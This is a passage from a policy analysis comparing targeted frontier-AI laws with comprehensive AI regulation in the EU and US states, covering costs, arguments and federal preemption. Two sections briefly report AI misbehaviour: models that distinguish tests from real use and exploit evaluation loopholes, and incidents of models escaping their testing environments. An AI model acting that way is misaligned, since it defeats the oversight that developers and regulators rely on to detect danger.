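The delay will have effects beyond the new start date, because the high-risk rules generally do not apply to systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The amendment clarified that this exemption covers further copies of the same type and model. So if the company in the hiring example starts selling its program in November 2027, it can keep selling it without meeting the requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Software changes often, which limits the loophole, but the exemption also rewards companies for not improving old products.

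The amendment made some duties lighter for good:

- Companies must now "support the development of" their staff's understanding of AI, where the original text required them to ensure a sufficient level of it.
- AI used only for convenience or efficiency in a product no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone.
- Machinery left the Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.
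- Small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small business, may use simplified documentation. For most violations their maximum fine is now the lower of the two figures, so a company with €100 million in turnover would risk €3 million instead of €15 million.

It also added the bans on sexual images and strengthened the AI Office, which now supervises most AI systems whose maker, or a company in the same group, also built the underlying general-purpose model. The office can fine an operator up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the operator refuses to comply with an order.

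The EU described all this as simplification "without reducing the level of protection". The digital rights network EDRi disagreed. Its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) called the package a vehicle for "substantive political deregulatory changes" and argued that the Commission should have provided guidance and enforcement capacity instead of reopening the law. EDRi is right about the job applicant, who has less protection until December 2027 than the original Act promised. Its alternative might have been better in 2025, but by July 2026 the standards were missing, and enforcing the duties on time would have meant punishing companies for not meeting requirements that nobody had fully specified.

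### Colorado: from preventing discrimination to giving notice

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, was the nearest American equivalent to the EU's high-risk rules. It covered AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending, housing and health care. Companies had to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, run risk-management programmes, assess the impact of their systems, notify consumers, and let them correct their data and appeal decisions, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). Only the attorney general could enforce it.

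According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the act was promoted as the country's first "comprehensive AI law". Governor Polis, who signed it, called for restraint and asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They could not agree during their regular 2025 session, and later that year they moved the start to 30 June 2026.

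By then Elon Musk's company xAI had also sued to block the law, and the US Justice Department had gone to court against its provision on diversity, equity and inclusion. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, said he would not enforce the act over the summer while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed SB 26-189, a rewrite recommended by a bipartisan committee, so the 2024 act never applied to anyone.

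| | SB 24-205, signed May 2024 | SB 26-189, signed May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | "High-risk" AI systems | Automated tools that process personal data and materially influence an important decision |
| Duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk programme and impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Notice to the person affected | Yes | Yes |
| Way to challenge a decision | Correction and appeal | Human review |
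| Start | Never took effect | 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it |

If a screening program wrongly rejects a tenant, the new law ensures that the tenant learns a program was involved and can ask a person to review the decision. This helps only tenants who read the notice and object. The 2024 act would have required the companies involved to check for discrimination beforehand. Civil rights law still forbids landlords to discriminate, including through software, but they no longer have a separate duty to find out whether their software is discriminatory.

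Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* calls the new statute "more targeted", and other law firms call it narrower. It covers fewer tools, but Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026) notes that it still applies to employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and essential government services. Colorado mostly made its requirements less strict, so its law is now broad and fairly light.

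#### Virginia and Texas

Virginia was one of two other states that considered the same model in 2025. Its legislature passed HB 2094, which would have put similar duties on developers and deployers of high-risk systems, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March. He argued that discrimination and privacy laws already protected people and that the bill's rigid rules would burden small firms most.

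Texas Representative Giovanni Capriglione first introduced HB 1709, which resembled Colorado's act. He replaced it with HB 149, which took effect in January 2026 and drops the duty of care and the impact assessments for private companies. It forbids developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm or crime, and it bars government agencies from social scoring. Unequal results alone do not prove intent, so an employer whose program unintentionally rejects far more women than men does not violate HB 149, although federal employment law may still apply.

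### Connecticut's SB 5

Connecticut instead covered a broad range of subjects by putting many separate rules into one act. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* counts 39 sections, which take effect between October 2026 and January 2028. They cover companion chatbots, hiring tools, social media, marks identifying AI-generated content, layoffs linked to AI, and whistleblowers at frontier developers. The law also regulates subscription services that use AI, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

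Connecticut's law requires employers to tell applicants and employees that they use automation in employment decisions, what personal data it considers and where that data comes from. This applies to tools that employers start using from 1 October 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Connecticut’s Lamont Signs AI Law With Employer Notice Mandate* (2026). The law also bans companies from offering minors a companion chatbot capable of sexually explicit conversation, according to International Business Times UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*. SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 do not cover harm to a teenager from a chatbot.

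Morrison Foerster (2026) describes Connecticut's SB 5 as "targeted", in contrast to a "comprehensive governance regime", and DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) calls it a set of separate bills "linked together". Both firms are describing the act's structure. Unlike the EU's act, it has no single duty that applies to high-risk AI in general. SB 5 covers more sectors and harms than any frontier bill, but it does not regulate credit scoring or medical decisions as Colorado's law does.

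Connecticut's legislature had debated the issue for several years, and Governor Ned Lamont had threatened to veto earlier bills. SB 5 passed the Senate 32–4 on 21 April and the House 131–17 on 1 May. Only about one legislator in nine voted against it in each chamber, although an International Business Times UK headline referred to heavy Republican opposition. Senators spent hours discussing its possible effects on business and innovation. In the House, several Republicans backed the bill and said that lawmakers had dealt with many of their worries about small companies, according to CT Mirror.

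The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, opposed SB 5 at a hearing in March and asked Lamont to veto it on 7 May. It warned of a "fragmented regulatory environment", Broadband Breakfast reported. Opponents of SB 53 had also complained about a patchwork of state laws. Lamont signed SB 5 later in May.

### What compliance costs

Most published figures for the cost of these laws are forecasts, because the EU's high-risk duties and Connecticut's hiring rules have not yet taken effect and Colorado's 2024 act never did. Companies have spent money preparing, but that spending partly reflects uncertainty about what the rules would require.

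In its April 2021 proposal, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. Together these come to between 5% and 9% of the system's price. Deployers would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The study behind these figures estimated the staff time each requirement would take and multiplied it by a wage, so the result depends heavily on those guesses about time.

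Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used the same study to reach a far higher total. His *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) forecast a cost of €31 billion over five years, and up to €400,000 for a business with €10 million in turnover that deployed a high-risk system. Three of the study's researchers, Laurer, Renda and Yeung, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). They objected that Mueller had applied the cost of high-risk systems to AI spending in general, though only a small share of systems would be high-risk, and had ignored the work that careful companies already do.

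The reply weakens the €31 billion estimate more than the €400,000 one. The smaller figure is more plausible for some companies, because most of it is the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch. A maker of medical devices already has such a system, but a start-up with eight employees probably doesn't. Neither forecast accounts for the 2026 amendment's simplified paperwork, which is meant for companies like the start-up, or for the rules on general-purpose models, which lawmakers added later.

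The 2026 amendment contains the only official statement that resembles an observation of the burden. It says delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities had made it "heavier than expected", but gives no figure.

American estimates are weaker. In November 2025 CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption once the laws are removed. He assumed how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity, and most of the savings would disappear if those assumptions were wrong. The estimate is therefore of little use for judging what a company pays to comply with Colorado's or Connecticut's rules.

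A broad law can cost more in total than a narrow one even when each company pays less. If ten frontier developers each buy a $1 million audit, the total is $10 million. If 5,000 companies each spend €14,500 on one high-risk system, the upper end of the Commission's 2021 estimate, the total is €72.5 million. The first evidence of actual costs may come from Colorado, where companies must start giving notices and arranging human reviews on 1 January 2027 if the courts let the law take effect.

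## The arguments for targeted and for comprehensive law

A frontier AI bill and a law like the EU's protect people from different harms, so a legislature can't choose between them on compliance costs alone. The choice depends partly on which harms it should deal with first, and partly on what it can pass and enforce.

### The case for targeted law

In October 2024, a month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months and to keep the rules "as surgical as possible". It proposed that developers publish their safety policies and a set of risk evaluations for each new generation of models, with some way to verify the published claims. Anthropic also wanted the law to push companies towards good policies, since a company could publish a very weak one. It was unsure how to do this and listed several options, including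 a legal standard that the policies would have to meet. Anthropic had voluntarily followed such a policy since September 2023, so the proposal would have required less change from it than from a competitor that had none.

#### Severe risk is concentrated in a few developers

The central argument for targeted law goes like this:

1. The AI systems most able to cause mass casualties or very large damage are the most capable general-purpose models.
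2. Only a few companies can build them.
3. Those companies can reduce the risk better than the people who use the models.
4. So a law against catastrophic risk should put its duties on those companies.

The second premise has good support. Anthropic pointed out that a frontier model takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips, which makes it easy to track. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies with revenue above $500 million. The first premise is strongest when a dangerous ability is new and weakens over the following years as smaller models catch up.

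People disagree most about the third premise. Anthropic argued that a chatbot reaches consumers as a single general product that can summarise a document or, in principle, help someone plan an attack. Nobody can write a rule for every use in advance, so the safeguards belong in the model. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, added that a government cannot enforce limits on use against users, let alone against AI systems.

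The best objection is that the developer often can't see the facts that matter. If an employer ranks applicants with a chatbot, the fairness of the result depends on the employer's criteria and the records it feeds in. Anthropic partly conceded this, writing that distinctions by use "may make more sense" for businesses that build products on its models. The premise is plausible for biological weapons but weak for hiring. The argument supports a targeted law on catastrophic risk, but it isn't a reason to leave other harms unregulated, and Anthropic did not claim it was.

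#### Small firms escape the burden

Much of the cost of compliance is the same for a small company as for a large one. A $1 million audit is a minor expense for the developers that Illinois covers but would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million. A law that exempts small firms spares them a cost that might stop them from competing.

Some critics doubted that the narrow bills spared small developers. Kevin Frazier argued that the RAISE Act's penalties might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones, and Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein worried that SB 1047 might burden small open-source developers more than the big labs. Salib replied that almost any rule costs a startup more than an incumbent, so the complaint would apply to every law. He added that very few startups can spend $100 million on training, and those that can could probably afford to write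 a safety plan.

A harder objection is that some exempt firms may be dangerous, as DeepSeek's success with a small team suggested. One answer is to set lower thresholds for lighter duties. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that wrongly including a company in a registration rule would create only some unnecessary paperwork, which they call "practically negligible" beside the risks. That is too dismissive for a firm with ten employees, but the argument is still a good reason to apply light duties more widely than demanding ones, as SB 53 does with its two tiers.

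#### Regulators can watch a few companies

Few regulators understand frontier models, and a narrow law gives them only a handful of companies to supervise. Its supporters therefore argue that regulators will enforce it better than a broad law.

However, regulating fewer companies doesn't necessarily take less work. Checking a frontier developer takes engineers who can test its models, while labour and civil rights agencies already know how to investigate an employer. Early evidence on enforcement is poor for both kinds of law. No authority announced any action under the EU's bans in roughly their first year. California had only a few large developers to watch, yet the head of the Assembly's privacy committee could not tell whether any of them was complying with SB 53. Narrow scope may make close supervision possible, but California hasn't yet shown that it leads to close supervision in practice.

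#### Narrow bills pass

Supporters of targeted law say that narrow bills are the ones that pass, and a bill must become law to protect anyone. The states' record suggests that a bill's stringency affects its chances of passing more than its breadth does.

| Bill | Breadth and stringency | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 24-205, Colorado, May 2024 | Broad and strict | Governor signed it; legislature replaced it before it took effect |
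| SB 1047, California, August 2024 | Narrow and strict | Governor vetoed it |
| HB 2094, Virginia, 2025 | Broad and strict | Governor vetoed it |
| RAISE Act, New York, June 2025 text | Narrow and strict | Governor signed it on condition of a lighter text |
| HB 149, Texas, 2025 | Broad and light | In force since January 2026 |
| SB 53, California, September 2025 | Narrow and light | In force since January 2026 |
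| SB 26-189, Colorado, May 2026 | Broad and fairly light | Governor signed it |
| SB 5, Connecticut, May 2026 | Broad and mostly light | Governor signed it |
| SB 315, Illinois, July 2026 | Narrow and light, apart from a yearly audit | Governor signed it |

None of the four strict bills survived intact, and all three of the broad, lighter ones became law. The sample is small, and governors had other reasons for their decisions. Still, reducing what a bill requires of companies seems to help it pass more than reducing the number of companies it covers.

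Salib made a more careful political argument in June 2025. He wrote that opposing a narrow bill because a better one is possible makes sense only if the critic can describe the better bill and has reason to expect it. He did not expect Congress to pass an AI safety law soon, and it has not passed one. He also thought that once one state had a good law, others would be more likely to copy it than to write incompatible ones. That has mostly happened, though the model was SB 53, not the RAISE Act he was defending. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

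#### What Anthropic has asked for since

Anthropic still supports narrow laws but now wants them to be much stricter. In August 2024, after some of the amendments it requested were added to SB 1047, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 but said it would have preferred a federal law. The eighteen months it had given governments to act ended in April 2026, when SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force.

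In June 2026 the company's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough. He wants qualified third parties to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aeroplane. This law would be targeted but not light-touch, though Amodei still says pre-release testing has "common-sense appeal across the political spectrum".

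He also said he had not asked for this in 2024 because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. He cited Anthropic's own safety policy, where requirements that turned out to matter very little could take up 95% of the compliance effort. The figure sounds like a rough impression, but the experience is relevant because a company can rewrite its own policy far more easily than a legislature can rewrite a statute.

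### The case for comprehensive law

#### Most present harm comes from use

Supporters of broad laws start from the harm that AI already does:

1. Most of it comes from how people use fairly ordinary systems, for fraud, fake intimate images or unfair hiring.
2. Lawmakers should give priority to harms that people are suffering now.
3. Frontier bills leave nearly all of these out.
4. So lawmakers should pass a law that covers uses across many sectors.

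Even some supporters of frontier bills accept much of this. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Marcus backed SB 1047 but complained that it was too narrow because it focused mainly on catastrophic harm.

There is extensive evidence for the first premise, but the harms are poorly measured. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that there are many documented cases of AI-generated scams, blackmail and intimate imagery, but limited systematic data on how common or serious they are. Discrimination is even harder to measure. Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford research centre, called AI discrimination a problem that "really doesn't exist". Casper and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a lack of evidence means there is no problem. Developers can easily train a language model not to insult a group of people,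 but the model may still associate that group with worse words and ideas. A hiring program could therefore pass an obvious test for bias and still be unfair.

The second premise is easier to challenge. The number of people harmed today is a poor guide to priorities if a rare event could be far worse. An event that kills 10,000 people and has a 1% chance of happening each year causes an average of 100 deaths a year, although about nine decades in ten would pass without one. The 1% is an invented figure. Nobody knows the real one, so people who agree on this arithmetic can still disagree about the law. Defenders of broad law can also reply that a government doesn't have to ignore fraud to prepare for catastrophe.

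#### Narrow laws give false reassurance

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) warned that a law on only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security". His argument depends on people hearing that the state has regulated AI safety and concluding that the problem is under control. They would then press less for protection they still need, because the law would not cover dangerous smaller models or high-risk uses.

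Newsom offered no evidence for the assumption about public opinion, and later events have counted against it. Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than a year after he signed SB 53, more than half of US voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Most of those voters live in states without a frontier law, and some were probably thinking about electricity bills. But California's legislators have not relaxed about AI either.

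A broad law can mislead people just as easily. The AI Act has been in force since 2024, so Europeans could reasonably think it already protects job applicants, but its hiring rules don't apply until December 2027.

#### Separate laws leave gaps

Each narrow law has its own definitions, and some harms will fall outside all of them. Connecticut's SB 5, for instance, covers hiring tools but not credit scoring. A single act with general duties for high-risk AI should leave fewer gaps, and it gives businesses one set of terms to learn.

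The claim that a comprehensive law would be more complete in practice is weak. The EU's high-risk duties apply only to listed uses and exempt many older systems, and the EU had to amend the Act to ban the kind of fake sexual images that caused the scandal on X. It did so fairly fast, with the new bans applying less than a year after the Commission opened its investigation. Any law needs amendments of this kind. A short bill is often the quicker way to deal with an obvious harm, though a general duty helps most with unforeseen uses.

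### Existing law and resilience first

A third group doubts that either kind of AI law should come first. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute has long defended "permissionless innovation". The Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises his view as letting experiments go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted law to deal with specific abuses. Here "targeted" means laws against particular misconduct, such as fraud, rather than frontier bills. Another opinion piece in the Washington Examiner supports this view with the example of the early internet, when no regulator foresaw the online shops and small businesses that would follow.

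The argument assumes that lawmakers can correct their mistakes after the harm appears, which is true of a misleading advertisement but not of a pandemic. Direct evidence of safety can also mislead, because a system may work well until it fails. Casper and colleagues cite the *Challenger* space shuttle, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. If regulators can't predict the benefits of a new technology, they can't predict its harms either, so the internet comparison supports flexible rules at least as well as it supports having none.

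Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to basing policy on forecasts of disaster. In *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote, they argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. In a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they put resilience at the centre of policy. Patching old software and preparing hospitals for outbreaks would be useful however likely an AI catastrophe is, and whether an attacker used a frontier model, a small one or no AI at all.

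Resilience works less well where attackers have a large advantage. Amodei thinks this is true of severe biological attacks, which could be much harder to defend against than cyberattacks. Defenders also benefit from the early warning that disclosure laws can give. Resilience therefore works well alongside a disclosure law, but relying on it instead of one is risky.

#### Must regulation cost innovation?

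Thierer and many defenders of light-touch laws assume that stricter rules reduce innovation. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, disagrees. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she attributes Europe's lag behind the United States in technology mainly to causes other than its stricter digital rules, including a fragmented market, weak venture funding, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting talent from abroad.

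This is a good reply to anyone who treats the size of Europe's technology companies as proof that regulation fails. But a law could still add a modest burden that larger causes hide, and most of the EU AI Act's duties took effect after she wrote. Anthropic accepts that no regulation has "literally zero burden" but claims that its safety research has often helped its other research. Both can be true, and the net burden will differ from one duty to another. A requirement to publish a document will rarely delay a product, but a government power to block releases could.

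### The evidence dilemma

These disputes all involve what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Acting early may lock in rules that don't work, but a government that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm and perhaps be too late to prevent it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the dilemma in its analysis of SB 53 to answer critics who thought there was too little evidence to justify any law.

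Casper and colleagues propose reducing the problem of thin evidence by separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, such as a ban on releasing a dangerous model. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to assess risks and report incidents. Thin evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence.

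A cheap rule can be justified on weaker evidence than an expensive one. As a rough example, if eight large developers each paid $1 million a year for an audit, the total would be $8 million. Audits that prevented only $1 billion disasters would be worth that amount if they cut the yearly chance of one by at least 0.8 percentage points. For a $100 billion disaster, 0.008 points would be enough. Nobody knows whether audits achieve either reduction, but a rule that kept every new model off the market for months would need to achieve a much larger one to justify its cost.

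Companies often oppose process rules on the ground that what they report can later be used as evidence for a stricter law. Casper and colleagues accept that this can happen, but reply that the new information would have persuaded officials to pass that law, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

Targeted disclosure laws follow this reasoning, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* endorsed it, arguing that carefully tailored policy can speed up the science that later policy needs. Comprehensive laws can gather evidence too. Casper and colleagues listed 15 goals for process regulation, from registering models to protecting whistleblowers, and scored seven jurisdictions against them in February 2025. By their scoring, the EU fully met nine and the United States one. SB 53 has since met several of the others in California.

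Comprehensive laws can address established harms such as discrimination without waiting for proof that the harm exists, but it is hard to know which precautions work. The EU ran into this problem when it had to postpone its high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sorts risks by severity and timing. It argues that a company can't wait for conclusive evidence before addressing severe harms, but can put off work on risks that depend on abilities AI doesn't have yet. It predicts few sudden jumps in ability as long as investment grows steadily, so there should be some warning.

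The warning may be harder to detect than that suggests. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Nat Purser, whose institute wants mandatory audits, also said in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. If so, waiting won't necessarily bring better evidence. This weakens the third position most, but it also weakens the case for laws that impose a safeguard only after a test finds a dangerous ability.

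Advocates who exaggerate weak evidence can also make it harder to act on strong evidence later. Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* describes how some advocates stressed AI-designed pathogens to get officials' attention, then lost credibility when later evidence suggested that the current risk was limited.

### A first step or a stopping point

Supporters of light laws often predict that a weak law will lead to a stronger one, because officials gain experience and the public becomes better informed. Sceptics predict that a weak law will use up the political will for a stronger one, because legislators will point to the existing law and move on. Psychologists have studied a similar question in individuals, testing whether people who agree to a small favour become more willing to grant a big one. The results are mixed and may not apply to legislatures.

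Industry tended to believe the first prediction. In September 2025, AI companies opposed SB 53 as the start of a slippery slope, according to *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025). OpenAI warned that the bill could become the "CEQA of AI innovation", referring to California's environmental review law, which a 1972 court ruling extended from public projects to private ones that need a permit.

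The record since then supports parts of both predictions:

- **California, 2024 to 2025.** The state went from a strict bill to a light one. Stanford Law School noted that politics had ruled out SB 1047's ban on risky releases, its mandatory audits and its regulatory board.
- **New York, December 2025.** SB 53 became the model to which Hochul cut the RAISE Act down. Here a light law in one state helped to weaken a stronger one in another, though she might have demanded cuts anyway.
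- **Illinois, July 2026.** Legislators started from the California and New York laws, added the yearly audit that Wiener had given up ten months earlier, and passed the result almost unanimously.
- **California, September 2026.** Newsom signed two audit laws that require no developer to have an audit. On 17 November Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, concluded that "so far it's just SB 53", and that the state still had no safety standard a model must meet before release.
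- **California, November 2026.** The next day Newsom proposed such standards, along with independent testing at every stage and emergency shutdowns. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would also gain the power to cap companies' use of AI to build more advanced AI.

California's experience is evidence against the claim that a light law exhausts political will. Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, was asking for something stricter than that bill within fourteen months of signing SB 53. According to Wiblin, who supports the plan, Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through, and about three-quarters of Californians wanted mandatory safety testing even before the recent incidents. OpenAI, which had warned against SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to add monitoring rules.

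But it is much less clear that SB 53 caused any of this. The first-step theory relies on disclosure producing evidence that persuades lawmakers. The most important evidence in 2026 was the attack on Hugging Face, which became public because the company announced it. Newsom's announcement cited dozens of incidents in which models had escaped their testing environments, and those might have led to the same proposals in a state with no frontier law. SB 53 probably did make the proposals easier to write, because California already had legal definitions, an office that receives incident reports and a list of covered companies' duties, which several of the proposals extend.

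Colorado and the EU both began with strict laws and then softened them, which neither prediction allows for. The sceptics' alternative to a light first step therefore has its own risks, because a strict law may not stay strict.

California's coming session will be a better test, since Newsom's proposals have not yet become law. Moses notes that a California bill usually takes effect the following January, and that an urgent one needs a two-thirds vote. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, so they could pass an urgent bill without Republican votes. If they pass only another voluntary scheme after a year like 2026, the sceptics' view will look much stronger.

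### Rivals or layers

The two approaches are compatible. Suppose a bank in Colorado uses a chatbot built on a frontier model to help decide who gets a loan. Under SB 53, the developer must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. If Colorado's new law takes effect in January 2027, the bank will have to tell applicants about the tool and let them ask for a human review. These duties fall on different companies and address different harms, so neither set makes the other redundant.

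Several governments already combine the two approaches. The EU and Connecticut each do so in a single act, while California uses separate statutes. Newsom's office claims that these now address nearly every major area of AI policy, including children's chatbots, deepfakes, privacy and workers. Leathley (2026) reported in October, in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, that legislators who had questioned AI executives at a hearing still wanted more. In California, "comprehensive" describes a collection of laws rather than a single act like the EU's.

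The two approaches compete for attention. Moses cites an estimate that only 15 people work full-time on AI safety legislation in California, and a group that small can't draft and defend many bills at once. Anthropic raised a different concern, writing that one of the worst outcomes for catastrophic risk prevention would be for people to associate it with "burdensome or illogical rules". This is a reason to keep the two subjects in separate bills, so that a fight over hiring software doesn't defeat a rule on biological weapons, but it isn't a reason to oppose the hiring bill.

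Overlapping laws also raise compliance costs. From January 2027, a large developer that has a serious incident may have to report it separately to California, New York and the EU, with different deadlines. Common definitions and a shared form would remove much of that cost without weakening any of the laws. Targeted and comprehensive laws become alternatives only when one displaces the other, as would happen if a narrow federal act also overrode the states' broader rules.

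## Federal proposals and the preemption of state law

Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law. Congress can specify in a statute which kinds of state rules it preempts, and where it hasn't, courts still set aside state rules that conflict with federal law. A federal law can set a ceiling, which bars stricter state rules, or a floor, which allows them.

A sponsor who calls a federal bill light touch is usually talking about the duties it adds. For a company that already has to comply with the laws of California, New York and Illinois, the net effect also depends on the state duties the bill would displace. A bill with many requirements could therefore reduce the company's total duties, and a bill with no requirements could change them more than any other by displacing state law.

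### The moratorium, the executive order and the White House framework

The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the 2025 budget bill was light-touch in that it added no duties for developers, but its net effect would have been a large cut in existing and future regulation. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it would have preempted all state AI laws that weren't generally applicable and replaced them with "essentially nothing". A state could still have prosecuted fraud committed with AI, but it could not have enforced a law like SB 53. The Senate struck out the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

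Its supporters tried again to pass preemption by attaching it to the annual defence bill, but that attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Some of the resistance came from Republicans. IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* reported that Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas opposed the revived effort, and that Senator Josh Hawley blamed it on industry lobbying.

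President Trump then tried to pressure the states directly. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the two main tools in Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from the part of a federal broadband fund not used for building networks. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that the order alone displaced none, since the task force still has to win in court.

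In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's 2024 AI act would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with a federal scheme. Colorado had already replaced that act in May. EPIC told the FTC that the agency had no power to preempt state law.

The order didn't stop the states from legislating. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and California, Connecticut and Illinois all enacted AI laws in 2026. The White House had more success in Utah, where it wrote to the state's Republican Senate leader in February that it was "categorically opposed" to Doug Fiefia's frontier bill, HB 286. A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator by more than two to one in the June primary, so the letter doesn't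 seem to have hurt him much with Republican voters.

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the goal as a light-touch national law that would preempt existing and future state AI laws. Such a standard could have reduced the burden on companies compared with the state laws they already had to follow in March 2026. EPIC called the framework "light on protection".

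The administration shifted its position slightly after April, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. According to CSIS, the White House briefly considered a form of government review of models before their release. The order it issued in June made the reviews voluntary.

### The Great American AI Act

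On 4 June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that combined preemption with duties for developers. Obernolte had supported the moratorium, and Trahan wanted more oversight of AI companies. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft a true bipartisan compromise and joked that everyone therefore hated it.

The draft would have made developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish a framework for catastrophic risk, report serious incidents within 15 days and undergo an audit twice a year. In return, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies develop AI models, but not how people use AI. The preemption would have ended after three years.

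Trahan's office published a list of the state laws affected, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) summarised:

- California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, would be preempted.
- So would part of California's SB 942, on watermarking AI-generated content.
- The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

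Roll Call noted that the bill itself did not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it, but the difference affects which duties developers would have kept. The draft had counterparts to the state frontier laws that state attorneys general could have enforced, so developers would have had similar duties under federal law. Trahan's office didn't claim that AB 2013 would be federalized, which suggests that the duty to describe training data would have lapsed.

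Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said the draft turned "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling. Unions and consumer groups also objected, and Broadband Breakfast reported that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that even the Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the draft, but not everyone in industry did. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted an objection to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

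The Institute for Law & AI thought Congress should reject the draft but pass a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. In July, the sponsors partly made both changes. They split the draft into separate bills so that each could go to the right committee (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The frontier rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

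### What the FRONTIER Act would add

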